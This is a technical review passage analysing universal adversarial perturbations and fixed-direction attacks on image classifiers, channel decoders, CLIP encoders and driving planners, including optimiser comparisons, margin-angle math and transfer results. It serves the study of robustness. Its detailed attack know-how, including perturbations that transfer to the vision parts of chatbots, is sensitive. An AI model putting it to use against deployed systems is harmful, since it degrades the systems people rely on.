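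The size of the perturbations is uncertain. The paper also describes the budget as one-thousandth of the signal's energy, but energy is proportional to the square of the norm, so 0.001 of the norm is only one-millionth of the energy. A random perturbation that small would raise the noise power in this test by less than 0.001%. Yet the random perturbation increased errors by 29%, more than chance would explain over a million test frames, so the actual perturbations may have been larger than the stated budget. The ranking of the attacks is still informative if they all had the same limit.

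The paper also gives two different results for the gradient-based UAP against ECCT at 6 dB on a longer code, which has 60 message bits in 121. One table lists 200 frames per error and another lists 800. The PCA attack's figure is 110, so its advantage is either less than twofold or about sevenfold.

### Better searches for a universal perturbation

The gradient-based UAP was a weak baseline in both studies, so the fixed direction should be compared with stronger universal attacks. Researchers were improving the search for a shared vector well before 2022. *Fast-UAP* (2019) speeds up the 2016 algorithm. In that algorithm, pushes that point in different directions partly cancel, so the vector can grow slowly. If the current vector is (3, 0), a push of (2, 0) lengthens it to 5, but a push of (−2, 0) shortens it to 1. Fast-UAP favours pushes that point roughly the same way as the current vector.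 A fixed-direction attack could also use the image that produced the (−2, 0) push, by giving that image a negative magnitude.

Liu and colleagues measured how much the search gains from gradient aggregation, their 2023 method for keeping small gradient entries from cancelling large ones. Using 10,000 ImageNet images and an L∞ budget of 10/255, they got these average fooling rates on five networks, each attacked with its own perturbation:

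| Optimiser | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient ascent | 92.8% |
| With gradient aggregation | 95.3% |
| With momentum | 95.2% |
| With both | 95.9% |

Momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next, helps almost as much as aggregation when there are plenty of images. With only 500 images, aggregation makes a much larger difference, raising the average from 63.0% to 78.6%. The method computes more gradients than ordinary ascent, so Liu and colleagues also tested a version that computes just as many but doesn't add them up before the final update. That version did markedly worse, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

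DM-UAP, Zhang and colleagues' dynamic maximin method from 2025, is meant to reduce overfitting to one fixed model and set of images. While searching for the perturbation, it adjusts the model's parameters and the images to minimize the loss, so the perturbation has to work against a range of harder cases. With 500 images, it improved the average fooling rate by about 12% over the best earlier method.

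Gradient aggregation and DM-UAP are still among the leading methods. *LymphNode* (2026) lists both as recent advances, along with RobustUAP, which searches for perturbations that still work after the image is changed, for example by rotation. To lock a network against unauthorised use, *LymphNode* adds a perturbation that makes the network useless. It uses an older method that needs no training images, because the perturbation only has to work on one known network.

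Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Stochastic Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Fixed Optimization Constraint* that existing algorithms, whose constraint changes during the search, can converge only within a very small region, which weakens the perturbation. Their method uses a fixed constraint that suits any sample with high probability, and it adds random noise to the search. They also bound the algorithm's stability, a measure of how much its result depends on the particular training samples. The bound falls quickly at first, then rises slowly towards a fixed limit, so this dependence stays limited even in a long search.

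In some settings the attacker can't add an arbitrary vector. For example, the entries in a loan application have to agree with one another, so changing a debt without changing the debt-to-income ratio would reveal the attack. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest shared vector that changes the classification of every training example and still respects such rules. The researchers note that earlier methods oscillate because different examples pull the vector in conflicting directions. Their method gives each example its own adjustable weights for misclassification and for each rule. These weights determine how strongly the search responds to a condition the example doesn't yet meet. They report success rates 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points above the strongest earlier method, while running at least 45 times faster.

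Nishad and colleagues compute each perturbation from examples of a single class, which gives the attacker some of the freedom to choose a sign. In the earlier two-class linear example, the best vectors for the two classes point in opposite directions, so an attacker who knows each input's class and uses the matching vector would do as well as a fixed-direction attack with free signs.

*Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) uses an evolutionary search instead of gradients. The search keeps a population of candidate perturbations, combines the most successful ones and randomly changes some of their values. An earlier evolutionary method gave no credit to any candidate that exceeded its pixel limits, so it couldn't distinguish candidates slightly over the limits from those far over them. The newer method instead subtracts a penalty that grows with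 the excess size, and it tightens the limit as the search proceeds. After 64 rounds, the perturbation reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6% on GoogLeNet, from 76.1% to 30.9% on ResNet-50 and from 81.1% to 58.2% on ViT-B/16, an image classifier based on the transformer. In an example run, the misclassification score rose only from 51.6% to 54.7% while the pattern became much fainter, so most of the improvement in that run was in making the pattern less visible.

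### Comparisons with a fixed direction

Liu and colleagues compare their method with seven other universal attacks, including Khrulkov and Oseledets' singular vectors, but not with a fixed direction whose magnitude varies between images. Wang and colleagues compare theirs with earlier evolutionary methods. *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (2026) optimises a single number instead of a direction. It tries 1,000 evenly spaced values between −ε and ε, keeps the one that most increases the average loss of several classifiers, and adds it to the whole test set. The sign and size are the same for every input, so this is also a universal perturbation. No study appears to have directly tested a fixed direction against one of the newer optimisers on the same networks and with the same budget.

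The published figures for VGG-19 on ImageNet give only a rough comparison. Liu and colleagues' best universal perturbation fooled 97.7% of images, and Choi and Farnia's fixed direction with free magnitudes fooled 94.6%. Under its L∞ budget, the universal perturbation has an L2 norm of at most 3,880. If the fixed direction's budget was 5,000, the universal perturbation fooled more images with a smaller change. If it was 2,600, the fixed direction came within about three percentage points with a budget one-third below that maximum.

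## How much strength is lost by not choosing a new direction for each input?

A fixed direction rarely points along the shortest route from an input to the decision boundary, so the attacker has to move the input further than a per-input attack would. The extra distance depends on the angle between the fixed direction and the shortest route, and on how the boundary curves.

### The cost of a poor angle

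Suppose a two-class network computes a score f(x) and predicts "positive" while the score is above zero. If g is the gradient of the score at x, moving a short distance s straight against g lowers the score by about s‖g‖₂. If the boundary is flat, its distance from x is therefore

r = f(x)/‖g‖₂

This distance is the margin, and it is also the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Moving by τ along a fixed unit direction δ changes the score by τ(δ·g) = τ‖g‖₂ cos θ, where θ is the angle between δ and g. To bring the score down to zero, the attacker needs a magnitude of

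|τ| = r/|cos θ|

with the sign opposite to that of cos θ. For example, a score of 10 and a gradient of (3, 4) give a margin of 2. Along (1, 0), the cosine is 0.6 and the attacker has to move the input by 3.33. Along (0.8, −0.6), the cosine is zero, and no magnitude is enough.

| Angle to the input's own gradient | Magnitude needed for a margin of 1 | Largest margin within reach at a budget of 10 |
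|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 10 |
| 45° | 1.41 | 7.07 |
| 60° | 2 | 5 |
| 80° | 5.76 | 1.74 |
| 85° | 11.5 | 0.87 |
| 89° | 57.3 | 0.17 |
| 90° | none is enough | 0 |

An angle of 60° only doubles the perturbation norm needed to fool an input, but the required norm rises steeply over the last few degrees before 90°. With the norm limited to ε, a per-input attack fools every input with r ≤ ε, while an attack along a fixed direction fools only those with r ≤ ε|cos θ|.

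With more than two classes, each input has a boundary with every rival class, and moving along the fixed direction may cross a more distant boundary before the nearest one. If the nearest boundary is 1 away, with its shortest path at 85° to the fixed direction, and another is 3 away at 60°, the attacker must move 11.5 to cross the first but only 6 to cross the second. The angle to the nearest boundary can therefore overstate how much strength is lost.

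### Directions chosen at random

The squared cosines between a gradient and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the average squared cosine with a random direction is 1/d. For a photograph with 150,528 coordinates, the typical cosine is about 0.0026, and a perturbation along a random direction must be about 388 times as long as the smallest one that works. The required length varies widely because some random directions are even closer to perpendicular to the gradient. For a two-class linear classifier, half of random directions require a perturbation more than 575 times the margin, and one in ten require more than about 3,100 times the margin.

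*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends this to an attacker who chooses the best perturbation for each input within a random m-dimensional subspace. The subspace captures about m/d of the gradient's squared length, so the attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times the margin. For the photograph, ten random directions reduce this factor from 388 to 123, and about 1,505 directions (1% of d) reduce it to 10.

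Tests of the formula used four networks, with 1,000 images for each and a new random subspace for every image. With m equal to 1% of d, the formula predicts a factor of 10. The measured averages were 10.4 for VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet, 10.5 for a small network on MNIST's handwritten digits, and 11.0 for one on CIFAR-10.

For nonlinear networks, the theorem requires nearly flat boundaries. The boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 5d/m times the margin, multiplied by a constant that is close to 1 for large subspaces. When m is 1% of d, the radius must be about 500 times the margin. For a single direction in a photograph, 5d/m is more than 750,000, and the constant is also much larger. The averages were measured only down to m at 1% of d, so they don't directly confirm the factor of 388 for a single direction.

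A subspace can contain recognizable patterns. Fawzi and colleagues built one from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with about one dimension for every 228 coordinates. A faint combination of these words changed the label a classifier gave an image without visibly changing the image.

### How well do images share a direction?

An attacker can do much better than a random direction if the decision boundaries near different images face similar ways. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether they do in 2016, using CaffeNet. For each image in a validation set, they computed the smallest perturbation that changed the label, which is perpendicular to the boundary at the point it reaches. They scaled these normal vectors to length 1, made them the columns of a matrix and computed its singular values. The values fell quickly, whereas those of a matrix of random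 unit vectors fell slowly, so a small subspace contained much of the normals' length.

They then picked a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images they had not used to build the matrix. It fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of them, compared with 10% for fully random vectors and 85% for their universal perturbation.

The angle formula gives a rough check on the 38%. The paper puts the length of random noise needed to fool most ImageNet images at about 20,000, which implies a typical margin of about 52. If the 100-dimensional subspace fully contained every normal, a random vector in it would have a typical cosine of 0.1 with each normal. A vector of length 2,000 would then cross the nearest boundary for about 40% of images if its sign were the same for all of them, or about 80% if the sign could be chosen for each image. The close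 match with 38% is partly luck, since the subspace contains only part of each normal and each image has many boundaries. But the estimate suggests that choosing the sign for each image could have helped this attack considerably.

These figures also give an estimate of how much strength is lost by using one direction for every input. A universal perturbation of length 2,000 is about 39 times the typical margin. On a flat boundary, it needs a cosine of only 0.026 with a typical image's gradient, or an angle of 88.5°, to change that image's classification. A good universal direction can therefore be almost perpendicular to most images' gradients, and needs only about ten times the alignment of a random direction.

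The ratio looks smaller under the L∞ norm, where attackers have compared universal budgets of 10 with per-input budgets of 2. But an L∞ budget of 2 allows an L2 norm of up to 776, about 15 times the typical margin, so that per-input attack was far larger than the smallest possible one. When the budgets are equal, the fixed direction fools fewer inputs. On channel decoders, per-input PGD caused about 4.5 times as many errors as the PCA direction with a shared magnitude.

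For some networks, the per-input perturbations may have hardly any shared direction. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports that a random vector from the span of the first five singular vectors of these perturbations fooled 36% of images on average, compared with 1.7% for networks trained on adversarial examples. The paper concludes that the per-input perturbations of the adversarially trained networks have no shared direction. However, such training usually also increases the margins, which would lower the fooling rate even if the directions stayed the same.

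### From alignment to a guaranteed fooling rate

In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert use margins and angles to derive a lower bound on the fooling rate for binary classifiers. The fooling rate is the share of inputs in one predicted class that the attacker can move into the other. The attacker fixes a subspace in advance, then can move each input by up to ε in any direction within that subspace. If the subspace is one-dimensional, this is a fixed-direction attack in which the attacker chooses the sign and size of the move for each input, although the paper calls it a "universal adversarial perturbation".

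The bound depends on whether the subspace is adversarially viable. A subspace is adversarially viable at level (α, p) if the projection of the unit gradient onto it has length at least α for all but at most a fraction p of inputs. For a line, this length is the cosine of the angle between the line and the gradient. A line that is viable at level (0.2, 10%) is therefore within 78.5° of the gradient for at least 90% of inputs.

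Their theorem on top eigenvectors shows how to find such a subspace. The attacker takes the matrix M from the PCA attack, but with every gradient scaled to length 1, so that its eigenvalues add up to 1. Let s be the sum of the m largest. The span of the corresponding eigenvectors is then viable for any α below √s, with

p = (1 − s)/(1 − α²)

The average squared length of the projections is s. If a share q of the inputs have projections shorter than α, their squared lengths are below α² and the rest are at most 1. So s is at most qα² + (1 − q), which rearranges to the formula.

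With s = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the theorem guarantees that at most 13% of inputs have an alignment worse than α. With s = 0.1 and α = 0.2, that limit rises to 94%. The theorem can never guarantee a useful angle for more than a fraction s of the inputs, because a few well-aligned inputs could account for the whole average. This makes it very conservative for photographs, where a cosine of 0.026 may be enough.

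To get from angles to a fooling rate, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert have to allow for curvature. Suppose the score's gradient has length at least G and changes by at most ρ per unit of distance. Moving by s in the best direction within the subspace lowers the score by at least αGs − ρs²/2. As long as s is at most αG/ρ, that is at least half of what a flat boundary would give. For budgets up to αG/ρ, then,

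fooling rate ≥ (share of inputs with r ≤ αε/2) − p − q

where q is now the share of inputs whose gradient is shorter than G.

For example, if a direction has α = 0.2 and p = 10%, and G = 1, q = 5% and ρ = 0.02, the bound holds for budgets up to 10. If 80% of inputs have a margin of at most 1, moving 10 along the direction fools at least 80 − 10 − 5 = 65% of them. On a flat boundary, an attack with the same budget would reach margins of up to 2 along this direction, and up to 10 if it chose a new direction for each input. Doubling the budget to 20 doesn't improve the guarantee, because beyond 10 the gradient could turn so much that moving further no longer helps.

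The fooling rate also has an upper bound if the score is a convex function of the input. The score then falls no faster than its gradient predicts, so the fooling rate can't exceed the share of inputs with r ≤ αε, where α is now the best alignment of any input. If all inputs have the same alignment, the margins in the lower and upper bounds differ only by a factor of two.

Another of their theorems covers networks whose gradient changes by at most a small amount c within the budget, such as wide networks with random weights. The proof shows that the attack reaches margins up to (α − c/G)ε, which is 1.5 in the example if c = 0.05. The printed theorem omits a factor of α and would give 7.5, which exceeds the limit of 2 on a flat boundary.

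They tested the bounds on simulated data with small two-layer networks and on MNIST with a trained network that separates zeros from eights. In one set of tests, they attacked within random subspaces of various dimensions. In another, they computed the top eigenvector from the gradients of 1,000 examples and used it to attack a separate test set. The largest eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, the fooling rate rose quickly with the budget, and every measured rate was above the bound. These tasks are far simpler than ImageNet, so the results give little indication of how tight the bound would be there.

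The eigenvector tests also subtracted the mean gradient first, which the PCA attack doesn't do. The guarantee still holds, but the subtraction can discard the best direction. For a linear classifier, all the unit gradients are identical, so subtracting their mean leaves only zeros, even though that shared gradient is the best attack direction.

### When the boundary curves towards the input

The angle formula can overestimate the loss of strength if the boundary curves towards the input. If the boundary is a circle of radius R and the input is inside it, at a distance r from the edge, an attacker who moves the input at right angles to its gradient reaches the circle after a distance of √(2Rr − r²). With r = 1, that is about 14 for a radius of 100 and 141 for a radius of 10,000, whereas the same move would never reach a flat boundary. The distance is the same for both signs, so a shared vector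 can use this kind of curvature as well as a fixed direction can.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) argue that curvature of this kind explains much of the success of universal perturbations. For linear classifiers with k classes, their limit on the perturbation's length grows as √(k − 1), because the boundary normals fit in k − 1 dimensions. The same theorem covers other flat boundaries, but a deep network's normals typically span more dimensions than there are classes. The resulting limit is too large to explain why such small perturbations succeed.

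They therefore looked for directions along which the boundary curves towards many inputs at once. Using 100 CIFAR-10 images and LeNet, a small network, they averaged the curvature around the images and kept the most curved directions. Random vectors from this subspace fooled nearly 85% of validation images and were one-fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool most images. That roughly matched their 2016 algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the leading subspace of normals didn't reach such high rates.

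This is consistent with the nearly flat boundaries that Fawzi and colleagues observed, because strongly curved directions are rare and a random direction almost always misses them. Curvature is another reason PCA can miss the best direction at larger budgets, because the score may change slowly at first along a line towards which the boundary curves sharply.

If a class's boundary curves in every direction, an attack along even a random direction can succeed. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert prove that if a class's region is a ball of radius 1 in 784 dimensions and its inputs are spread evenly through it, moving them all by 0.2 in any one direction takes at least 98% of them outside. Photographs evidently don't fill their classes' regions like this. In 150,528 dimensions, the same result would predict that a random vector with 4% of an image's norm fools the classifier on almost 100% of images,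 but such vectors fooled CaffeNet on only 10%.

### Adding more directions

An attacker could prepare m perpendicular directions and combine them differently for each input. On a flat boundary, the squared cosines add up, and the magnitude needed is

r/√(cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₘ)

With one direction at a cosine of 0.1, the attacker needs a perturbation 10 times the margin. Combining four such directions reduces this to 5 times, but if the attacker can use only one of the four at a time, it stays at 10. A list of separate directions helps only if different inputs align with different directions on the list.

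Choi and Farnia propose an extension in which every perturbation lies in a subspace spanned by a few universal vectors. They prove an equilibrium result for it but report no experiments. The penalty argument behind the PCA attack still applies if (δ·g)² is replaced by the squared length of each loss gradient's projection onto the subspace. Among m-dimensional subspaces, the span of the top m principal components maximizes the average of these squared lengths, so those components are the best choice of universal vectors.

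The gain from each extra direction depends on its eigenvalue. Suppose the gradients have length 1 and the three largest eigenvalues of M are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The root-mean-square cosine is then 0.45 with one direction, 0.55 with two and 0.59 with three. For an input with that alignment, the required perturbation length falls from 2.24 times the margin to 1.83 and then 1.69. If the remaining eigenvalues are all small, it would take many more directions to bring that length close to the margin.

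In a linear classifier, an attacker can match the best per-input attack by combining directions from a fixed set. The normal to each decision boundary is the difference between two classes' weight vectors, so with ten classes the normals fit in nine dimensions, and nine well-chosen directions are enough. With 1,000 classes, 999 directions are enough, which is less than 1% of the number of coordinates in a photograph.

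Deep networks have a similar structure around each input, but it changes from one input to the next. In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) treat the class scores as linear near an input and calculate the smallest perturbation that makes the runner-up's score equal to the predicted class's score. If w is the difference between the gradients of the two scores and h is the gap between the scores, the perturbation is hw/‖w‖₂². With w = (3, 4) and a gap of 2, it is (0.24, 0.32), which has length 0.4. All such perturbations for one input lie in the span of its class-score gradients, which has at most as many dimensions as there are classes. This span differs between inputs because the gradients do, so the result does not limit how many directions all inputs together need.

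Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many directions work for a single input. On MNIST, they found an average of 44 perpendicular perturbations per image, each with an L2 norm of at most 5, that fooled a fully connected network. For a convolutional network, the average was 15. They prove that at most 1/α² perpendicular directions can have a cosine of α or more with the same gradient, so a cosine of 0.2 allows up to 25. An attacker thus has many workable directions for each image, but these may differ greatly from one image to the next.

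Using more than one direction also requires more information about each input. An attacker with gradients can project them onto the subspace spanned by the directions. With m directions, an attacker who can only query the network has to search over m coefficients instead of one. For ten directions, just testing every combination of signs at full strength takes 1,024 queries per input, compared with two for one direction.

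### What a line can't do

A per-input attacker can often choose which wrong label the model predicts. An attacker restricted to a fixed line has far fewer labels to choose from. In a linear classifier, each class score changes at a constant rate along the line. Far enough in one direction, the model predicts the class whose score rises fastest in that direction. Far enough in the opposite direction, it predicts the class whose score fell fastest in the first. Suppose three classes start with scores of 3, 0 and 3, which change by 2, 0 and −1 per unit of distance. The model predicts the first class on one side and the third on the other, but never the second.

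*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found a similar limit in deep networks. Perturbations along a single gradient direction mostly failed to produce a chosen ImageNet label, however large they were. For one image, the paper also mapped the predicted labels across a plane spanned by a gradient and a random direction. The plane contained between 9 and 21 of the 1,000 labels, depending on the network. The single-direction perturbations followed each image's own gradient, so one direction shared by all images is unlikely to do better.

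An attacker can still aim every input at the same label, as *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* does with targeted perturbations. Untargeted universal perturbations often have a similar effect. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded which label most images of each class received under a universal perturbation for GoogLeNet, they found that a few labels attracted many classes. With a fixed direction, the attacker might get a second set of labels by reversing the sign, but still couldn't freely choose a label for each input.

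A fixed direction also can't adapt to where an object appears in the image. Suppose a network is sensitive to a small pattern wherever the object appears, and the object can be in any of 16 separate positions. The gradients for different positions don't overlap, so they are perpendicular. A direction that covers all 16 equally has a cosine of 1/4 with each gradient, so it needs four times the L2 norm of a perturbation placed only where the object is for the same effect. Varying the magnitude only makes the whole pattern stronger, weaker or inverted, so most of the perturbation always falls where the object isn't.

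## Do fixed directions transfer better between networks, and does game theory explain it?

Choi and Farnia proposed fixed directions mainly to improve transfer. On ImageNet, their directions fooled other networks more often than gradient-based universal perturbations (UAPs) did. Much of that lead is probably because the directions are stronger attacks overall, since they lead by about as much on the networks used to compute them. The game-theoretic explanation concerns a classifier that adapts to the attack, but the networks in the tests stayed fixed.

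### How similar are the vectors for different networks?

Choi and Farnia computed a UAP and a fixed direction for each of six ImageNet networks. For all 15 pairs of networks, they measured the cosine of the angle between the two UAPs and between the two directions. The cosines for UAPs ranged from −0.01 to 0.01. Those for directions ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 in absolute value, averaging 0.24 (an angle of about 76 degrees). On the three datasets of smaller images, the average cosine for directions was 0.40 to 0.46, and no cosine for UAPs exceeded 0.07.

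The sign of the cosine between two directions has no meaning here, because PCA can return either δ or −δ, and reversing the sign of every magnitude turns one attack into the other. Five of the 15 ImageNet cosines are negative, but a cosine of −0.29 shows as much similarity as one of 0.29.

The signs of the cosines reported for CIFAR-10 are inconsistent with one another. The DenseNet-121 direction is 57 degrees from the ResNet-18 direction (a cosine of 0.54) and 43 degrees from the ResNet-34 direction (0.73), so the two ResNet directions can be at most 100 degrees apart. But their reported cosine of −0.70 would put them 134 degrees apart. A cosine of +0.70 would fit, so the software may have returned the same vector with opposite signs in different comparisons.

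The near-zero cosines between UAPs are weak evidence that the networks themselves differ. In the 2016 experiments, shuffling the sample images produced nearly perpendicular UAPs for a single network. A gradient search can likewise end at one of many good vectors, while PCA has only one best line if the largest eigenvalue is unique. To show that the networks differ, one would have to compare these cosines with those between UAPs from repeated searches on the same network, which Choi and Farnia don't report.

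Similar directions also don't guarantee good transfer. With EfficientNet-V2-S as the target, the direction from DenseNet-121 had the lowest cosine similarity to the target's own direction, 0.13, but fooled the target on 76.0% of images. The direction from CaffeNet had the highest similarity, 0.32, and fooled it on only 45.2%. Because a network has many harmful directions, even UAPs almost perpendicular to the target's own UAP fooled it on between 10.5% and 63.9% of ImageNet images.

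### Fooling rates on other networks

To measure transfer, Choi and Farnia sort images into four groups. In two of them, the transferred attack changes the images' labels. Their score is the fraction of all images that fall in those two groups, so it should equal the ordinary fooling rate.

However, the paper prints identical definitions for the last two groups. Both include only images that the target's own attack would fool and the transferred attack doesn't, so the formula counts these images twice and omits images that neither attack fools. Suppose the transferred attack fools 60 of 100 images, and the target's own attack would fool 30 of the remaining 40. The fooling rate is 60%, but the printed formula gives 60/(60 + 30 + 30), or 50%.

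The results suggest this is only a misprint. When the source and target are the same network, the printed formula always gives 100%, but the tables list each network's ordinary fooling rate, such as 96.7% for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The scores for different networks are therefore probably ordinary fooling rates too.

With six networks, each collection gives 30 combinations of a source and a different target. The averages are:

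| Collection | Direction, source network | Direction, other networks | UAP, source network | UAP, other networks | Pairs in which the direction did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 94.6% | 63.4% | 71.9% | 42.3% | 30 of 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 43.9% | 54.6% | 30.3% | 30 of 30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.0% | 68.1% | 74.6% | 60.5% | 20 of 30 |
| TinyImageNet | 98.3% | 84.5% | 94.9% | 84.4% | 12 of 30 |

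On ImageNet, the fixed direction's fooling rate is 21 points higher than the UAP's on other networks, but it is already 23 points higher on the source networks. Both attacks lose about 30 points on a new network, so the direction keeps 67% of its original fooling rate and the UAP keeps 59%. On CIFAR-10, both keep about 55%. The UAP keeps a larger share on CIFAR-100 (81% against 75%) and on TinyImageNet (89% against 86%). By this measure, the direction transfers better than its initial strength would predict only on ImageNet.

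Results vary widely between pairs of networks. On ImageNet, the direction computed on DenseNet-121 fooled CaffeNet on 47.0% of images, compared with 10.5% for the UAP. On TinyImageNet, the UAP computed on CaffeNet did better against VGG-19, fooling it on 83.5% of images, compared with 72.3% for the direction. Choi and Farnia don't report how many labels a random vector of the same length would change. Some of the apparent transfer on TinyImageNet, where every attack does well, may come just from the size of the perturbation.

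The transfer results also confirm that the gradient-based baseline was weak. The UAP for ResNet-18 fooled ResNet-50 on 63.9% of ImageNet images, while ResNet-50's own UAP fooled it on 56.3%. An attacker searching on ResNet-50 could have found either vector, so the search missed a better one.

A better-optimised UAP might close the gap. The 2016 algorithm's L∞ perturbation for VGG-19 fooled five other networks on 53.6% to 73.5% of images. Choi and Farnia's direction for VGG-19 fooled its five other target networks on 50.3% to 64.9%. The two tests used different budgets and mostly different targets, but an ordinary UAP can evidently transfer about as well as a fixed direction.

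### Which network sets the magnitudes?

Choi and Farnia use the same symbol, τᵢ, for each image's magnitude in the transferred attack and in the target's own attack, but they don't specify which network's loss determines it.

If the attacker computes the magnitudes on the source network, the attack needs no access to the target, as in an ordinary black-box transfer attack. Computing them on the target instead requires its gradients, or at least its outputs for queried inputs, and only the direction transfers. The UAP doesn't use that access, so a comparison with it would favour the fixed direction.

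Choosing the sign and magnitude for each image on the target could help substantially. If adding a vector fools the target on half of the images, subtracting it also fools half, and the two outcomes are independent, an attacker who can try both signs fools the target on 75% of images, even though the vector is no better. On the source networks, free magnitudes added only about three points on ImageNet, but they could matter more on a network that the direction suits less well. Transferring the direction with a shared magnitude would remove this ambiguity, but Choi and Farnia report that version only on the source networks.

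### Do ordinary universal perturbations transfer badly?

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* compares how well targeted universal and per-input perturbations transfer when both are made by PGD within the same L2 budget. The researchers computed the perturbations on a ResNet-18 that sorts ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes, then measured how often another ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 assigned the perturbed images to the target class. To avoid favoring the stronger attack, they counted only perturbed images that had fooled the source network. The universal perturbations still transferred much less often than the per-input ones for every target class.

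The paper's explanation involves non-robust features, which are patterns that help a network find the correct label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Networks trained separately on similar data tend to learn some of the same patterns, so an attack that uses them transfers. To measure how much information about these features a perturbation contains, the researchers perturbed each training image towards a random class, relabelled it as that class and trained a new network on the result. With per-input perturbations, the new network classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly, even though its training labels were unrelated to the original images. With universal perturbations, its accuracy was only 23.2%, compared with 10% for guessing.

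The loss begins well before a perturbation has to work for every image. Accuracy was 57.1% when the researchers optimised each perturbation for two images, 34.3% for 16 and 19.1% for 256. A fixed direction also applies one pattern to every image, so it may lose much of the same information, though the paper doesn't test this.

Other shared vectors have transferred well. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) trains a network to produce UAPs for CIFAR-10. The UAPs it made for VGG-19 caused a 61.2% error rate on ResNet-101, only 5.4 points below the rate on VGG-19.

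Using a singular vector doesn't guarantee good transfer either. Kuvshinova and colleagues tested their dense hidden-layer vectors on all 72 source-target pairs of nine networks. In 70 pairs, the fooling rate was between 7% and 35% and averaged about 20%. The two exceptions were the vectors for DenseNet-161 and ResNet-152, which fooled Inception-V3 on 90% and 88% of images, although Inception-V3's own vector fooled it on only 28%. The researchers cropped or padded the vectors to fit networks with different input sizes, which makes these two results harder to interpret.

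Transfer can depend as much on the target network as on the source. Kuvshinova and colleagues' sparse vector for EfficientNet-B0 fooled that network on 37% of images but DenseNet-161 on 79%. A high transfer rate may simply mean that the target is easy to fool.

*On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* reports that perturbations transfer well between AI decoders but poorly to conventional ones. At 6 dB, a gradient-based UAP computed on the decoder ECCT for a 121-bit code raised the error rates of two other AI decoders by factors of about 15 and 19, and those of two conventional decoders by factors of less than 1.4. PGD perturbations computed for ECCT raised the two AI decoders' error rates much more, by factors of about 190 and 310. The transfer tests don't include the PCA direction, so they don't show whether its advantage on ECCT carries over to other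 decoders.

### Recent tests with one shared vector

The largest recent improvement comes from optimising one vector against many networks. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, attacked CLIP encoders, networks that represent images and captions in a common space and provide the visual part of many chatbots. They used an ordinary UAP with an L∞ budget of 12/255 and tested it on nine encoders that had played no part in the search. Their success rate is the percentage by which accuracy falls relative to its original level, so a drop from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. Averaged over eight image collections, the results were:

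| Encoders available during the search | Average success rate on unseen encoders |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% |
| 16 | 69.2% |
| 32 | 73.6% |
| 64 | 75.6% |

At each step, the search uses only a few of the encoders, favouring those that the current perturbation fools least. With 16 encoders, choosing at random still gave 66.9%, so the variety of networks mattered more than the selection rule. Using one encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16 and took 0.3 GPU-days instead of 8. The perturbation also worked against larger systems built on CLIP, lowering the caption-quality score of the model BLIP2 by 64.1% on one set of photographs.

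Huang and colleagues kept the attacker's budget and freedom the same, so the 27-point gain from using 64 encoders instead of one comes entirely from a better search. An attacker could presumably also compute a fixed direction from the gradients of many networks, by adding their matrices M together and finding the top principal component of the sum. If some networks have much larger gradients than others, the attacker would first have to rescale the gradients so that those networks don't dominate the sum.

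Architecture still limits transfer. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations from convolutional encoders worked poorly on transformers, but those from transformers did transfer to convolutional encoders. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested four planning systems for self-driving cars by adding one perturbation to every frame from a camera. Across the 12 combinations of different source and target systems, transfer was close to zero between families and partial within one family.

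*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) summarises earlier explanations for such patterns, which link transfer to how closely a perturbation aligns with a model's weights, the model's complexity, and the similarity of perturbations across related architectures. None of these explanations requires the target to respond to the attack.

### A game in which the attacker moves first

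Choi and Farnia explain transfer with a game between an attacker and a classifier. For a universal perturbation, the attacker first chooses δ. The classifier player then sees δ and chooses the best classifier f from a set F, for example all networks with a given architecture:

maximise [ min over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ] over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

The idea is that if a perturbation still does harm after the classifier has adapted to it, it must also work against every other member of F. In universal adversarial training, the classifier instead chooses first and the attacker responds.

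The error rate can depend on whether the attacker or the classifier moves first. Suppose there are two inputs, −1 with a negative label and +1 with a positive one, and the attacker can shift both by the same amount, up to 1.5 in either direction. The classifier predicts "positive" above some threshold. If the attacker moves first and shifts the inputs to 0.5 and 2.5, a threshold of 1.5 classifies both correctly. If the classifier moves first and sets the threshold at 0, the attacker can shift the inputs to −2.5 and −0.5, so the positive input is misclassified. The attacker can cause at least one error whatever the threshold, so the error rate is zero when the attacker moves first and at least 50% when the classifier does.

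A pure Nash equilibrium is a pair of fixed choices that neither player can improve on alone. Writing L(δ, f) for the average loss, the pair (δ*, f*) is an equilibrium if

L(δ, f*) ≤ L(δ*, f*) ≤ L(δ*, f) for every allowed δ and every f in F

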